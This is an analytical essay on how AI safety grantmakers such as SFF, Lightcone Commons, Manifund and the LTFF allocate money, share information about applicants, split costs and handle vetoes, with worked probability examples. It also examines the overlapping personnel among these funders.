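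In the first round of turns, Ana gives $1,000 to the campaign, and the other five give $5,000 between them to the course. The next dollar is worth 9.95 to Ana if it goes to the campaign and 7.95 if it goes to the course. Each further round lowers both values by 0.05, so the campaign stays ahead and Ana keeps giving to it. After 100 rounds the budgets are empty. The campaign has received $100,000 and the course $500,000.

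The five opponents have even helped the campaign by funding the course. If Ana had been the course's only funder, she would have stopped favouring the campaign once it had $40,000, and would have given $50,000 to each project. But the opponents' money replaces hers in the course, which is funging again, so the campaign gets twice as much.

Her colleagues could halve the campaign's grant by pretending to prefer projects that Ana doesn't care about. The course would then get only $50,000. Mowshowitz thinks SFF has been unusually good at getting people not to game the process and at shutting out those who try.

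The three settings from 2021 describe how useful money would be and weren't designed to express harm, so a recommender who thinks a project is dangerous and one who thinks it's pointless would both give it nothing. Even if the software accepted negative numbers, one from another recommender wouldn't affect Ana's turns, because her virtual copy uses only her own curves.

An objection can have a small effect through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant that SFF's software creates by averaging everyone's curves. If the five opponents put the campaign at zero, the average value of its first dollar is only 1.7. The course is still worth 3 after receiving $500,000, so the simulated recommender's money would go there first. A negative score could matter for a project with two or three supporters if it pulled down an average that would otherwise be high enough. But most of the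 money SFF recommended still followed the preferences of individuals. The simulated recommender accounted for only $3.58M of $34.33M in 2025 and $10.40M of $63.13M in 2026.

### When support from a few people is enough

In 2025, SFF funded some projects that only one of its three recommender tracks supported. Six recommenders worked in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track and three in the Fairness Track. Of the 88 grants they recommended, 30 got all their money from one track, with nothing from the other two or from the simulated average. These 30 grants added up to about $4.5M, or 13% of the total. The largest was $754,000 from the Main Track for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

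Recommenders in the other tracks may have preferred other projects or never looked at these 30, so the figures don't show that anyone thought them harmful. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, had the opposite pattern. It got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated average, which favours projects that many people like at least moderately.

The tracks don't protect against one person's mistake, because recommenders can fund projects outside their own track. Under the rules in the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, every application with guaranteed eligibility went to all three tracks of the Main Round. In the earlier example of a project worth −1, each funder had a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. With 12 independent recommenders, there is an 87% chance that at least one makes that mistake.

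To support a project, a recommender has to prefer it to other uses of the money, not just think it worthwhile. If money is so scarce that only projects with an estimated value above 1 get any, the chance that at least one of the 12 recommenders supports the harmful project falls to 24%. The S-process is therefore riskier when there is a lot of money and few good applicants. In 2021 the recommenders distributed $9.6M, and any one of them would have returned a substantial part of it if put in charge of the whole amount, so a project that looked better than nothing had a good chance of being funded. By 2026 Mowshowitz could have used far more money than the round had, so a bad project needed a supporter who was more wrong about it.

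Discussion reduces the risk further if Ana's colleagues can change her mind, but they may find it easier to discourage people who were never enthusiastic. In 2021, even a vague remark about an applicant's competence could greatly reduce support for the applicant. Five people with a specific objection to a campaign can expect to discourage other recommenders who mildly like it, but they can stop Ana's money only by persuading her.

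Otherwise, those who object have to convince the funder. Giving Ana a smaller budget is a crude way to act on their objection. If the funder cut it to $50,000, she would still put all of it into the campaign, and any other projects she might have supported would lose funding too. The funder can instead remove one grant in a final adjustment without affecting the rest.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender, makes many complaints about how SFF runs the S-process but describes the basic idea as attractive. People with different perspectives can each fund the best projects by their own standards, without the funder giving any of them much power. An excellent project that only one person understands can get money this way, whereas a fund that averages scores would refuse it. An SFF grant therefore shows other funders that someone on the panel of recommenders was enthusiastic, but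 not that the whole panel approved.

### The company's right to refuse

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. According to the fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to arrange. It can therefore object to a grant and decline to "facilitate" it, and is most likely to do so if it believes the downside risks outweigh the benefits. SFC considers this choice part of its basic freedom to act or not act.

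Within SFF, this freedom works as a veto. Ana's campaign could win her support and still receive no money through the round. Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz or anyone else could in principle fund it by another route.

A veto held by one organisation is less drastic than the rule discussed earlier, under which any of five funders could block a grant. If SFC judges projects about as well as a single recommender, the harmful project has about a 14% chance of getting past both the 12 recommenders and SFC, compared with 87% without SFC. SFC would also wrongly block 16% of projects worth +1. These figures assume that SFC reviews every project and that its mistakes are independent of the recommenders' mistakes. With a veto, SFC's judgement matters more than any single recommender's, so it has good reason to ask for advice.

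### Nine outside advisers

SFC set up the Advisory Organizations Panel in 2026 to advise it on grants where people disagreed about the balance of benefit and harm. It invited organisations that it trusted and had either recommended for funding or worked with before, and nine accepted. SFC asked them to review 30 to 35 of the roughly 200 applications in the round. For each one, they could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and add comments. SFC used the answers to decide which of these grants to arrange and which to refuse.

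Four participants agreed to be named:

- the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and field-building;
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley;
- FAR AI, the research organisation mentioned above;
- the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre technology policy think tank.

The other five haven't agreed to public identification.

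SFC typically tells recommenders how many positive and negative opinions a proposal received. It gives the same counts to speculators, the roughly 40 people who make SFF's quick grants. Only SFC's staff and the funders see each organisation's answers, so that the organisations can speak freely.

### A veto that SFC said was a mistake

SFC initially described the panel to recommenders and speculators as a body that voted on proposed grants and could approve or veto them. On September 9, 2026, SFC called this a miscommunication and said that the panel only gives advice, takes no formal part in the S-process and can't bind SFC. SFC attributed the mistake to internal confusion about the panel's role, and its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility.

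Even after the correction, a recommender could spend hours on a disputed proposal and support it, and the proposal could still fail. But the decision now belonged to SFC, which the recommender could question directly, rather than to nine organisations, most of them anonymous. The correction also made clear that a negative count couldn't decide the outcome on its own.

Manifund quotes an update that Ashkie published the same day. He wrote that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He also acknowledged that SFC had not facilitated some applications that SFF's evaluators had recommended. Because Ashkie was in charge, his admission is good evidence that the dispute was serious. Neither the quoted passage nor SFC's description of the panel gives the number of refused grants, the applicants' names or the panel's opinions of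 them.

The recommenders have said little in public. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written before the funders had made their decisions, complains briefly about "confusing policies on applicant eligibility". Some of these policies were meant to keep SFF from funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. The post says they wasted evaluators' time, left several groups of people uncertain, and risked losing good grants. Ashkie's reply to the post covered software faults, workload and the application form, but not these policies.

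The second recommender who endorsed that post also planned to write about the process, but SFF had suggested waiting to discuss the issue that worried them most until it had a final policy in September. They agreed, and didn't identify the issue in their comment. In a later comment, apparently from the same person, they said they no longer wanted to write about it because Lightcone Commons had resolved many of the problems and criticism would be "kicking SFF when they're down." Mowshowitz's account of the round is mostly about the workload and slow pace. So some evaluators clearly objected, but most of the public information about their objections comes from SFC.

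SFF's request to wait is understandable if the policy was still changing, since an early account could have misled applicants. It also meant that a critic stayed silent while the grants were undecided and public criticism might have affected them.

### Violence, public anger and advocacy

SFC gave two reasons for refusing to support some work. It doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, and it doesn't want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI.

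Few funders would dispute the first reason, though they may disagree about whether a particular statement advocates violence. The second is a prediction about how the public will react, and people who want the same outcome can disagree about it. For example, opponents of a campaign may expect angry messages to discredit AI safety, while its supporters may expect politicians to ignore anything milder.

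A panel member's negative opinion of an applicant who campaigns could reflect a disagreement about the effects of the applicant's past work, or about how much harshness in public debate is acceptable when the applicant thinks everyone's life is at stake. Evidence can settle only the first kind. For example, a panel member who works with legislators might know if the applicant's last campaign led to threats against researchers or made a sympathetic legislator stop taking calls.

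The restrictions on advocacy also fit poorly with Tallinn's priorities, which guide SFF's rounds. He wants certification of data centres, speed limits for AI development, liability laws, labelling requirements and off-switches. Most of these would need legislation or political pressure, so someone has to argue for them in public. Liron Shapira, a Main Track recommender in the 2026 round, encouraged people to apply to it in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026). He summarised the approach as "throw everything at the problem." An advocacy group that read this had little reason to expect the company running the round might refuse to handle its grant.

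SFC could have reduced the wasted effort by stating its limits in the call for applications. Applicants could then have decided whether to spend time on the form, and recommenders could have left out projects SFC would never arrange funding for. SFC may not have known its limits in April, but in that case it was developing a policy while people were relying on the old rules.

SFF's withdrawal of a recommendation in October 2026 was a separate matter, because it concerned a grantee's public statements and came after SFF had announced the grants.

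### How much the panel improves SFC's judgement

The panel fixes one weakness of the SFF process, in which recommenders lacked much of the outside information that professional grantmakers have. Organisations that work in the same area as an applicant may know the people involved or have seen the effects of their earlier projects. If SFC fears, for example, that a campaign will cause a backlash, but seven of the nine organisations disagree, that is a strong reason to let the grant go ahead.

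If nine organisations made independent errors of the same size as before, a majority would wrongly support the −1 project 0.7% of the time and wrongly oppose the +1 project just as often. SFC alone would make each mistake 15.9% of the time. The panel's real advantage is almost certainly smaller, because SFC chose organisations it already knew and trusted, which are likely to share some of its sources and assumptions, and so some of its mistakes. The four named members do differ in useful ways. For example, a policy think tank on the political right and a university research centre probably hear different things about the same campaign.

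The members also have their own interests. In 2025 SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR AI, $777,000 for FAI and $289,000 for CAIS. An organisation that hopes for another grant may hesitate to contradict SFC, or may be harder on an applicant who competes for the same money. Confidentiality protects members from angry applicants, but SFC's staff and the funders, whom members have the most reason to please, still see each answer.

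People with relevant expertise often have conflicts of interest. In 2025 SFF also recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of CAIS. If the 30 to 35 proposals included advocacy campaigns, CAIS was well placed to judge them, but some of the applicants may have been competing with its sister organisation. SFF's recommenders declare conflicts and can't fund projects where they have one. According to SFC's description of the panel, members can abstain, but the description doesn't mention a rule about when they must.

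Recommenders get only the counts, which are as hard to interpret as an unexplained refusal from another funder. Five negative opinions could be based on five separate incidents, on one incident everybody has heard about, or on dislike of the applicant's politics.

The funders are in a better position because they can see the individual answers, but they don't evaluate 200 applications themselves. SFC could give recommenders the reasons without the names, for example "three organisations mentioned the same protest, and one of them was there." Because there are only nine members, the wording of a comment might sometimes reveal who wrote it, so SFC would have to paraphrase some comments and leave out others, but recommenders would still have something to check.

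The applicant may be able to check a factual claim in an objection fastest. If a panel member confuses the applicant with another campaign group, the applicant could correct the mistake in a single email, but it doesn't see the individual answers. Before refusing the grant, SFC could ask the applicant about any factual claim that might decide the outcome, without revealing its source.

Outsiders would also learn more about the panel if SFC published how many disputed grants it refused and how many of those a majority of the panel had opposed. If SFC had refused 12 and the majority had opposed 10 of them, that would suggest SFC was mostly following advice. If the majority had favoured 10 of the 12, the refusals would reflect SFC's own caution, and adding more advisers wouldn't change much. SFC could publish these totals without naming an applicant or a panel member.

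SFC plans to invite new organisations to the panel over time. It expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes increasing chaos, because more of the proposed grants would then carry serious downside risks, and less often if things become calmer. SFC can refuse grants only in its own rounds. A project it turns down can still apply to Lightcone Commons, where Tallinn and Moskovitz are also funders and no funder can veto how another's money is spent.

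## Shared databases and funding platforms

A shared database or platform shows proposals, opinions of them, or both to many funders at once, so a funder doesn't need to know which colleague to ask about an applicant. Careful funders can find warnings this way, but there is also a risk that a careless funder will find a project that all the others turned down.

### The dispute over a central database

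The main argument for a central database is that it would reduce duplicated work. The team behind grantmaking.ai, the public database of projects, describes applicants who answer the same questions on five slightly different forms, and funders who each gather the same information from scratch. Outsiders can't tell whether a project has all the money it needs or will close next quarter for lack of $30,000. If every project had one up-to-date record, applicants would describe their work once, and new donors could find small projects without knowing the right people.

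The main objection comes from an online discussion in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. Someone connected with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, played devil's advocate against a participant called Kat. The objector worried that entrepreneurs would join a shared database, bring their usual tolerance for risk, and pay for projects without thinking about the harm those projects could do. The objector accepted a database shared by Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and Longview, preferably run by those organisations.

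Suppose three cautious funders see the project worth −1 from the earlier examples, and each funds it only if their own estimate of its value is above 1. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 7%. If five donors who fund anything they think is better than nothing also see it through a database, the chance rises to 61%. But adding the same five donors also cuts the chance that nobody funds a project worth +1 from 12.5% to almost zero.

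If everyone can read the proposals, critics might catch the harmful ones before anyone funds them. One objector doubted this, because small projects rarely get noticed or criticised on the EA Forum, where such criticism would probably appear. Many bad small projects could together do damage. The objector's example was the Future Fund, a large grantmaker that collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022. It had given a lot of money to little-known people and projects, some of which might have added to the excitement about AI or made later outreach harder.

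Another participant thought this concern was out of date, arguing that if only months remained to win a moratorium on AI development, funders should lower their bar and worry less about side effects. The objector replied that this depends on the project, because work on specific, verifiable safety standards could do a lot of good, but a vague campaign by people who didn't know the field could create opposition to better efforts later. The two disagreed about which projects are dangerous as much as about databases, since someone who thinks most campaigns are harmless has little reason to hide them from eager donors.

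A database that contains only proposals makes more funders aware of a risky project without giving them the reasons others refused it. Including those reasons would make the database safer, but funders often can't publish the most serious ones. A fully public database would therefore often publicize a risky project while omitting the strongest reasons for caution.

### A service that knows every refusal

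The objector instead proposed a trusted third party who would know about every proposal the participating funders had turned down and answer questions from cautious funders. Another participant, Tyler, had already pointed out that funders can ask each other directly, so the service would mainly help those who don't know whom to ask. The example below shows how a query might go, with some details filled in.

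1. Each participating funder tells the service which proposals it has refused. Nobody else can see the list.
2. A group planning a lobbying campaign emails a new donor, who likes the idea but wonders whether others have seen it.
3. The donor sends the service the name of the group and a line about the project.
4. The service finds that two funders refused it, and introduces the donor to both.
5. Each of those funders decides how much to say. One explains that it doesn't fund lobbying. The other says that a legislator's office stopped taking the group's calls after its last campaign, and suggests whom to phone.
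6. The donor checks the story and makes its own decision.

The donor gets evidence it can check, and nobody new learns about the campaign. The result is worse if the donor stops at step 4, because it then knows that two funders refused the campaign but not why, and one of them refused for a reason unrelated to quality. The service could reduce this risk by asking both funders for their reasons before it replies.

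Its weakness is that it relies on people choosing to ask. If two of the five less cautious donors hear about the −1 project from the applicant, there is a 34% chance that somebody funds it. If one of the two always asks and drops any project that the cautious funders refused, while the other never asks, the chance falls to 21%. The objector was worried about donors like the one who never asks.

The list would also be sensitive. It would name a large share of the field's unsuccessful applicants, so each funder would need a legal basis for sharing it. Because it would record only refusals, it would omit grants that funders made and later regretted, even though those funders may know more about the applicants than anyone else. None of the platforms described below works this way.

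### Proposals and reviews in public

Manifund instead made everything public. From January to November 1, 2026, about 167 projects received $7.05M there. A public proposal can also reach funders who don't take applications. For example, AISTOF has no open application form, so Manifund suggests that people who want AISTOF funding post a proposal on Manifund. AISTOF made 28 grants worth $2.77M through its Manifund account in the same ten months.

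Donors can publish their reasons too. Manifund lists regrantors' grants with the amount and an extract from each explanation. The regrantor Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, and was the only donor. He wrote that his view was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", and named one of them. This is very useful to the next funder, who can see that Becker's approval rests partly on other people's judgement and knows one person to ask. Without the note, the grant would have looked like one regrantor's independent and very confident opinion.

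However, the list shows only people who gave. A regrantor who read a proposal and decided against it can leave a comment, but has little reason to start a public argument over a project they aren't funding. So although any donor can see every project on Manifund, the site spreads evidence in favour of projects much better than evidence against them.

AI Safety Impact Markets, the platform that Dawn Drescher co-founded, tried to fill this gap with public critiques of projects. If a critique makes a specific claim, other funders can check it and the applicant can reply on the platform. This works best for flaws in a plan, such as a research question that somebody has already answered, and badly for a complaint from a former employee who doesn't want to be identified. When a project has no critiques, a donor can't tell whether it is sound or whether nobody has looked at it closely, which was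 the objector's point about small projects.

grantmaking.ai combines a database with reviews. Its plan was to build a profile of every project from public sources, which the people behind the project could then take over. They could add how long their money would last, how much they wanted to raise and where else they had applied. Experienced reviewers would publish their favourites with explanations, and other people could comment. An applicant has every reason to mention a pending application on such a profile and much less reason to mention a refusal.

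The team tested the idea with a round of small grants, for which the donor Anton Makiievskyi gave $1M. All applications, reviews and decisions were meant to be public. The round closed in July 2026, and Manifund gives the results:

| Stage | Applications | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 581 | 100% |
| Screened out | 143 | 25% |
| Endorsed by a reviewer | 91 | 16% |
| Funded | 33 | 6% |

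The average grant was about $30,000. At least 58 projects had a reviewer's endorsement but got nothing because the money had run out, so they are a good place for another donor to start. The 143 that were screened out are harder to interpret, because the total doesn't separate proposals outside the round's scope from weak or harmful ones. The remaining 347 were neither screened out nor endorsed. Reviewers may have disliked them, or nobody with the right knowledge may have read them.

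Unless reviewers explain their endorsements, donors see only their conclusions and not the evidence for them. Either way, the reviews mostly point donors towards projects rather than away from them. The team had hoped to give away about $1M a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on August 14, it said it had many ideas but that its plans would take time to settle. By November 1, it hadn't announced a second round.

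### What each participant can see on Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026, keeps proposals off the public internet but shows them to all participants. Mowshowitz, one of its evaluators, says the only restriction on joining is that participants must be trusted to keep things confidential. Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, discusses confidentiality with each new funder on a call. He also asks that funders see a substantial chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round.

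| Material | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Application | Funders, evaluators and direct grantors, who may show it to outside referees or say publicly that the project applied |
| Evaluator's ranking of projects | All funders and evaluators by default; the evaluator may also publish it |
| Written evaluation | The evaluator chooses: nobody else, named people, all funders and evaluators, or everyone except applicants |
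| Comment on an evaluation | Everyone who can see the evaluation |
| Final grant | The public, if the funder or an evaluator decides to announce it |

Applicants can leave out highly sensitive information. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* tells them to ask evaluators to contact them directly instead, and to state what confidentiality the evaluators would have to accept. Applicants therefore have some control over this information, but none over what evaluators write about them, which they can't see even under the widest sharing setting. This exclusion falls short of Sam Hilton's rule that funders shouldn't tell each other things they won't tell the applicant.

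Since funders can read nearly everything before they commit any money, someone could join, find a project that most evaluators dislike, and fund it. Habryka uses his call to check whether a donor is discreet and serious, not whether they're cautious. Mowshowitz hopes to attract donors who include people who may soon sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. He expects most of them to be busy and to have expertise in other fields. They resemble the newcomers people feared in 2023, but here they'd see the warnings next to the proposals, and many would donate somewhere anyway.

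Lightcone Commons suggests that funders spend about 50 hours on this material if they want to pick projects directly, 10 hours if they need to decide which evaluators to trust, and two or three if they bring their own evaluator. In ten hours, a donor can read a good sample of evaluations and watch a few recorded debates between evaluators, but will still rely on someone else's ranking for most individual projects.

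The rankings are called funding orders. Each evaluator says which project should get the first money, when a second project becomes an equally good use of the next dollar, and so on until the money runs out. Funders do the same, but they can rank evaluators as well as projects. A funder might give to the projects chosen by one evaluator, Alice, until they're only as good a use of money as Bob's, and then split the rest between the two.

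A funding order shares an evaluator's verdict, but incompletely. An evaluator may leave a project out because they think it would do harm or because they never opened the application, which the rules allow. Other people can tell which only if the evaluator writes down the reason. Lightcone Commons strongly encourages written explanations but doesn't require them. Evaluators still have a motive to write them, because funders are more likely to trust someone whose reasoning they can read, and evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them.

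Evaluators on Lightcone Commons see other people's verdicts before they form their own. Staff give each new application several ratings of one to five stars and add a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote the text. This saves a lot of reading, but it could start a cascade in which a project with one-star ratings never gets a careful look from anyone else. A commenter under the launch announcement asked whether staff would end up directing the money by their own criteria. Lightcone Commons could lower the risk of a cascade by hiding the stars until an evaluator has recorded a first impression.

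Lightcone Commons also imports applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Funds that join can bring in proposals they're already assessing, and evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, applications to the Epistemics Fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, automatically enter the main round too. By itself, an import only makes more funders aware of a project. It becomes a safeguard if the first funder's staff join as evaluators and write down what they know.

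The first round was much larger than the $15M to $25M Habryka forecast at launch, and by November 1 the platform expected about $45M. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants and published a report on the round. Several funders agreed to pay one grant jointly, $275,000 for the prediction-market company Manifold Markets. Some of the evaluators' opinions also reach donors outside the platform. In *Giving Tuesday* (2026), for example, Mowshowitz promised his blog's readers his top picks and an update on Lightcone Commons.

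### Quick grants and no vetoes

A project that can't wait for a funding round may get money from a direct grantor, someone a funder has given a budget for immediate grants. Suppose a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 in November, and funders award it $40,000 in the next round. The first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget, and the project gets the remaining $30,000. If the project is awarded nothing in that round, the grantor has $10,000 less to give away next time, although funders may refund part of the money if the project came close to being funded.

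The reimbursement rewards grantors who can predict what the round will support. It should shrink the budgets of grantors with poor judgement, but only after they've made their grants. It may also discourage the unusual choices that are the best reason for having independent grantors, because a grantor who backs something nobody else understands loses the money.

Before these grants are paid, the funder can review each one itself, have staff go through a short checklist, or let the grantor act alone. Direct grants were limited in the first round. In later rounds, Lightcone Commons wants most successful applicants to get at least some money within one to two weeks, which leaves little time for anyone to raise a warning.

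Direct grantors, who can act fastest and on their own, may also miss warnings that already exist. They can see applications by default, but an evaluator can limit an evaluation to funders and other evaluators. An evaluator with a sensitive worry about an applicant is likely to choose that setting or a narrower one. A simple fix would be to let evaluators attach a notice to the application, visible to direct grantors, that reads "speak to me before you fund this."

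Habryka left vetoes out of the main round because he wants people with very different views to criticise each other's plans and still share the cost of projects they all like. He can still refuse to process a grant through the platform's own nonprofit or company. Unlike a refusal by SFC, this doesn't remove the grant from the round, because the funder can pay from its own account.

At the end of a round, each funder must approve its final list of grants. If one changes its list, all the others can respond, so a late warning can still spread. Once everyone has approved, funders promise to pay within two months, and Lightcone Commons bars any funder that fails to do so from all future rounds. Applicants need that promise, but the published rule makes no exception for a funder who learns something alarming soon after approving. The platform's final checks could still stop a payment, though Habryka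 expects that to be very rare.

### Why funders want to pay last

Lightcone Commons points out that in philanthropy, everyone wants to be the last to fund a project. A funder that waits for others to pay for a popular project has more money left for projects that only it cares about. Investors, by contrast, want to be early because early money buys more of a company.

An exchange in April 2024 shows the resentment this can cause. A commenter called Linda had heard that Open Philanthropy promised a project a grant, then cut it by the amount SFF had offered. She later heard from someone involved, corrected the story and apologised. Open Philanthropy hadn't broken a promise. The project had been in talks with Open Philanthropy when it received $200,000 in quick grants from SFF, and Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the smaller version of the project's budget, minus $200,000.

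The person involved still thought Open Philanthropy was wrong not to speak to SFF first. Open Philanthropy, rather than SFF, now had an extra $200,000 for its own priorities. The person also regretted not telling Open Philanthropy clearly that the project could have spent part of SFF's money on other work. An Open Philanthropy employee didn't recognise the case, but agreed that a funder generally shouldn't cut its grant by the full amount after agreeing to pay.

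This is funging, and it can be reasonable. Open Philanthropy made a similar deduction from another grantee's grant, and the grantee didn't mind because they had no use for more money. A project that is good with $100,000 may become harmful with $200,000 if it tries to grow too fast.

Suppose funder A thinks a project should receive $200,000 in total, and funder B thinks it should receive $500,000. A and B give away equal amounts each year.

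| How they deal with each other | A pays | B pays | Project gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows about the other | $200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| A pays first and B tops it up | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| B pays first and A stays out | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Each pays half of the total it favours | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| They split the cost on Lightcone Commons | $100,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |

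The project gets $500,000 in both the second and third rows, but A saves $200,000 by keeping quiet until B has paid. The applicant also has a reason to keep quiet, because it gets $700,000 if neither funder finds out about the other.

Habryka said in the 2024 exchange that he usually followed the rule in the fourth row when he recommended grants for SFF and Lightspeed. This rule treats both funders fairly but leaves the project with less than B thinks it needs. On Lightcone Commons, the two funders split the first $200,000, which they both support, and B pays the remaining $300,000 alone.

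If funders have different budgets, they split the shared part in proportion to what each is giving in the round. Jaan Tallinn offered up to $10M for the first round, and Andreas Stuhlmüller offered about $100,000. If they were the only two supporters of a $100,000 grant, Stuhlmüller would pay about $990 of it. A small donor can therefore back popular projects cheaply and keep most of their money for less popular ones.

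Splitting the cost makes it less tempting to hide an interest in a project. A could still leave the project out of its order and let B pay for everything, but it would save only $100,000 instead of $200,000. This would also be easier to catch, because the platform shows funders how they would share the costs. B can respond to a late change by cutting its own contribution. Mowshowitz thinks people can manipulate the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious.

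The split also gives B a reason to share what it knows. If B persuades A that the project is worth $200,000, B saves $100,000, so it gains by showing A its references, budget checks and results from earlier grants. But this is an incentive to share good news, and mentioning a mild doubt about the project leader could cost B $100,000.

Someone who thinks the project is harmful gets no such reward for speaking up, and may not achieve much by doing so. If a warning persuades A to withdraw, B's bill rises from $400,000 to $500,000 and the project still gets the same amount. The warning saves A's money, but it prevents harm only if B also listens or decides the project isn't worth the higher price.

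This applies only to money inside the round. Coefficient isn't among the funders that Lightcone Commons has named, so if a project raises $100,000 on the platform, Coefficient could still reduce its next grant to that project by the same amount. To avoid that, somebody has to contact Coefficient before it decides. Open Philanthropy and SFF failed to contact each other in time over the $200,000.

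## Whether the funders form a closed circle

Open Philanthropy and SFF had every opportunity to talk about that $200,000, and didn't. Critics of AI safety funding have the opposite worry. They think that a small group of people who know each other decide who gets money, and that anyone outside the group has nowhere else to go. The charge combines several claims, each of which could be true without the others:

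- The same people work for or advise several funders.
- These funders consult each other and leave other funders out.
- Applicants whom insiders know do better than equally good strangers.
- One bad opinion closes many doors.

Public records show who holds several roles. For the rest, nearly all the evidence is testimony from former grantmakers and disappointed applicants.

### The same people at several funders

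From 2021 to 2023 the LTFF and Open Philanthropy shared staff, money and oversight. Asya Bergal joined the LTFF in June 2020, became its chair in February 2021 and took a job at Open Philanthropy two months later. Max Daniel, who chaired the LTFF's sister fund for effective altruism infrastructure, joined the same Open Philanthropy team in November 2022. Claire Zabel supervised both of them there. She also sat on the board of the British charity that housed EA Funds, and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds. Open Philanthropy supplied a substantial part of both funds' budgets and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year.

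Parikh described these links in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), which announced that EA Funds and Open Philanthropy would move apart. Since the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, he and Open Philanthropy had both become keener on a visibly independent grantmaker. They hoped people would be more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that EA Funds could back work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. According to the update, Daniel would step down as chair in August 2023 and Bergal in October, and Parikh would meet a different board member instead of Zabel.

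The separation covered only the chairs, so other fund managers could still work at Open Philanthropy, and EA Funds didn't firmly commit to keeping even that rule. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5M for each fund. It was still paying two thirds of the matched money, but only after another donor had decided to support the fund. The LTFF used up its match by December 2023, which implies that other donors gave about $1.75M.

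Bergal's two jobs also had advantages. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023), she wrote that reading the LTFF's open applications showed her what people wanted to work on. This led her to push her team at Open Philanthropy, the larger funder, to decide faster and look into some areas sooner.

In 2026 many of the overlaps run through Lightcone Commons:

| Person | Role at Lightcone Commons | Other roles in grantmaking |
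|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | Runs it and evaluates | LTFF manager until it closed; SFF recommender in 2021 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Evaluator | SFF recommender in 2021 and 2026, among other rounds |
| Caleb Parikh | Evaluator | Led the LTFF; advises the Transformative AI Fund |
| Lowe Lundin | Evaluator | Heads the Transformative AI Fund |
| Scott Alexander | Evaluator | Ran ACX Grants |

These are five of the fifteen evaluators that Manifund lists. The true overlap with SFF may be larger, because two of SFF's twelve recommenders in 2026 are anonymous. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, and the programme's former head moved to the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

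Two funders can share a person and still be separate funders. In the earlier example of five funders and a harmful project, suppose the same person decides for two of them, leaving four separate judgements. The chance that somebody funds the project falls from 58% to 50%, and the chance that everybody misses an equally good project rises from 0.01% to 0.06%. Both changes are small. A shared evaluator matters much more if colleagues at both funders defer to them, and you can't tell from job titles whether they do.

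### Who gets asked

The private channel that Linch described in 2023 was for "legible-to-us grantmakers", mainly the LTFF, its sister fund for infrastructure, Open Philanthropy, Lightspeed, Manifund and possibly Longview. Linch didn't think it could systematically include academic groups, government bodies or rich individuals.

Most of the likely members already had close ties. The LTFF and its sister fund had the same parent organization, and Open Philanthropy provided much of the funding for both. Habryka, an LTFF manager, also recommended grants for Lightspeed. Manifund was the main newcomer.

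Leaving out private donors had a drawback, because some of them had assumed the LTFF would approve projects it had already rejected, and had funded those projects on that basis. But Linch's reason was practical, since a university department has no grantmaker on call who remembers why it refused someone, and a wealthy individual may not want anyone to know that they give.

The funders on Linch's list now control a smaller share of the money. According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient, Longview, Manifund and the LTFF gave about 84% of the 2025 total, but they and the LTFF's successor expect to give about 65% in 2026. Part of that drop depends on a guess that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250M. Without the foundation, the 2026 share would be 76%.

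Some of the funders Linch thought out of reach now fund projects alongside those inside the circle. For instance, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others, back a fund of over £27M run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Whether these funders also tell each other about applicants isn't public.

### Being known to the right people

Rebecca Kagan, a former LTFF manager, gave the most direct testimony in a comment under Bergal's post. Kagan wrote that the managers relied heavily on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so applicants they had heard of were much more likely to get money. The LTFF found it easy to fund effective altruists and rationalists (a related community interested in clear reasoning), and was much less likely to notice promising people from elsewhere. It also tended to rely on Open Philanthropy's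 view of a person or organisation when a large or unfamiliar proposal would have taken a long time to assess.

Kagan blamed a lack of time more than favouritism. Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on top of other jobs, with little training but a fair amount of power. Kagan first left because of other duties, then decided not to return, partly because she had doubts about moving money mainly within existing social circles with so little supervision. Her criticism is more credible than a rejected applicant's complaint because she had helped to run the fund, but she gave no figures.

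Mowshowitz reported something similar about SFF's 2021 round. SFF has no formal tie to effective altruism, yet he thought the round was "largely captured by the EA ecosystem", and most of the money went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding. He said knowing insiders helped in three ways. Applicants with connections knew that the round existed and what it rewarded. Recommenders who had met an applicant, or trusted somebody who had, could skip hours of checking. Familiar groups also got the benefit of the doubt, because recommenders expected them to avoid anything embarrassing.

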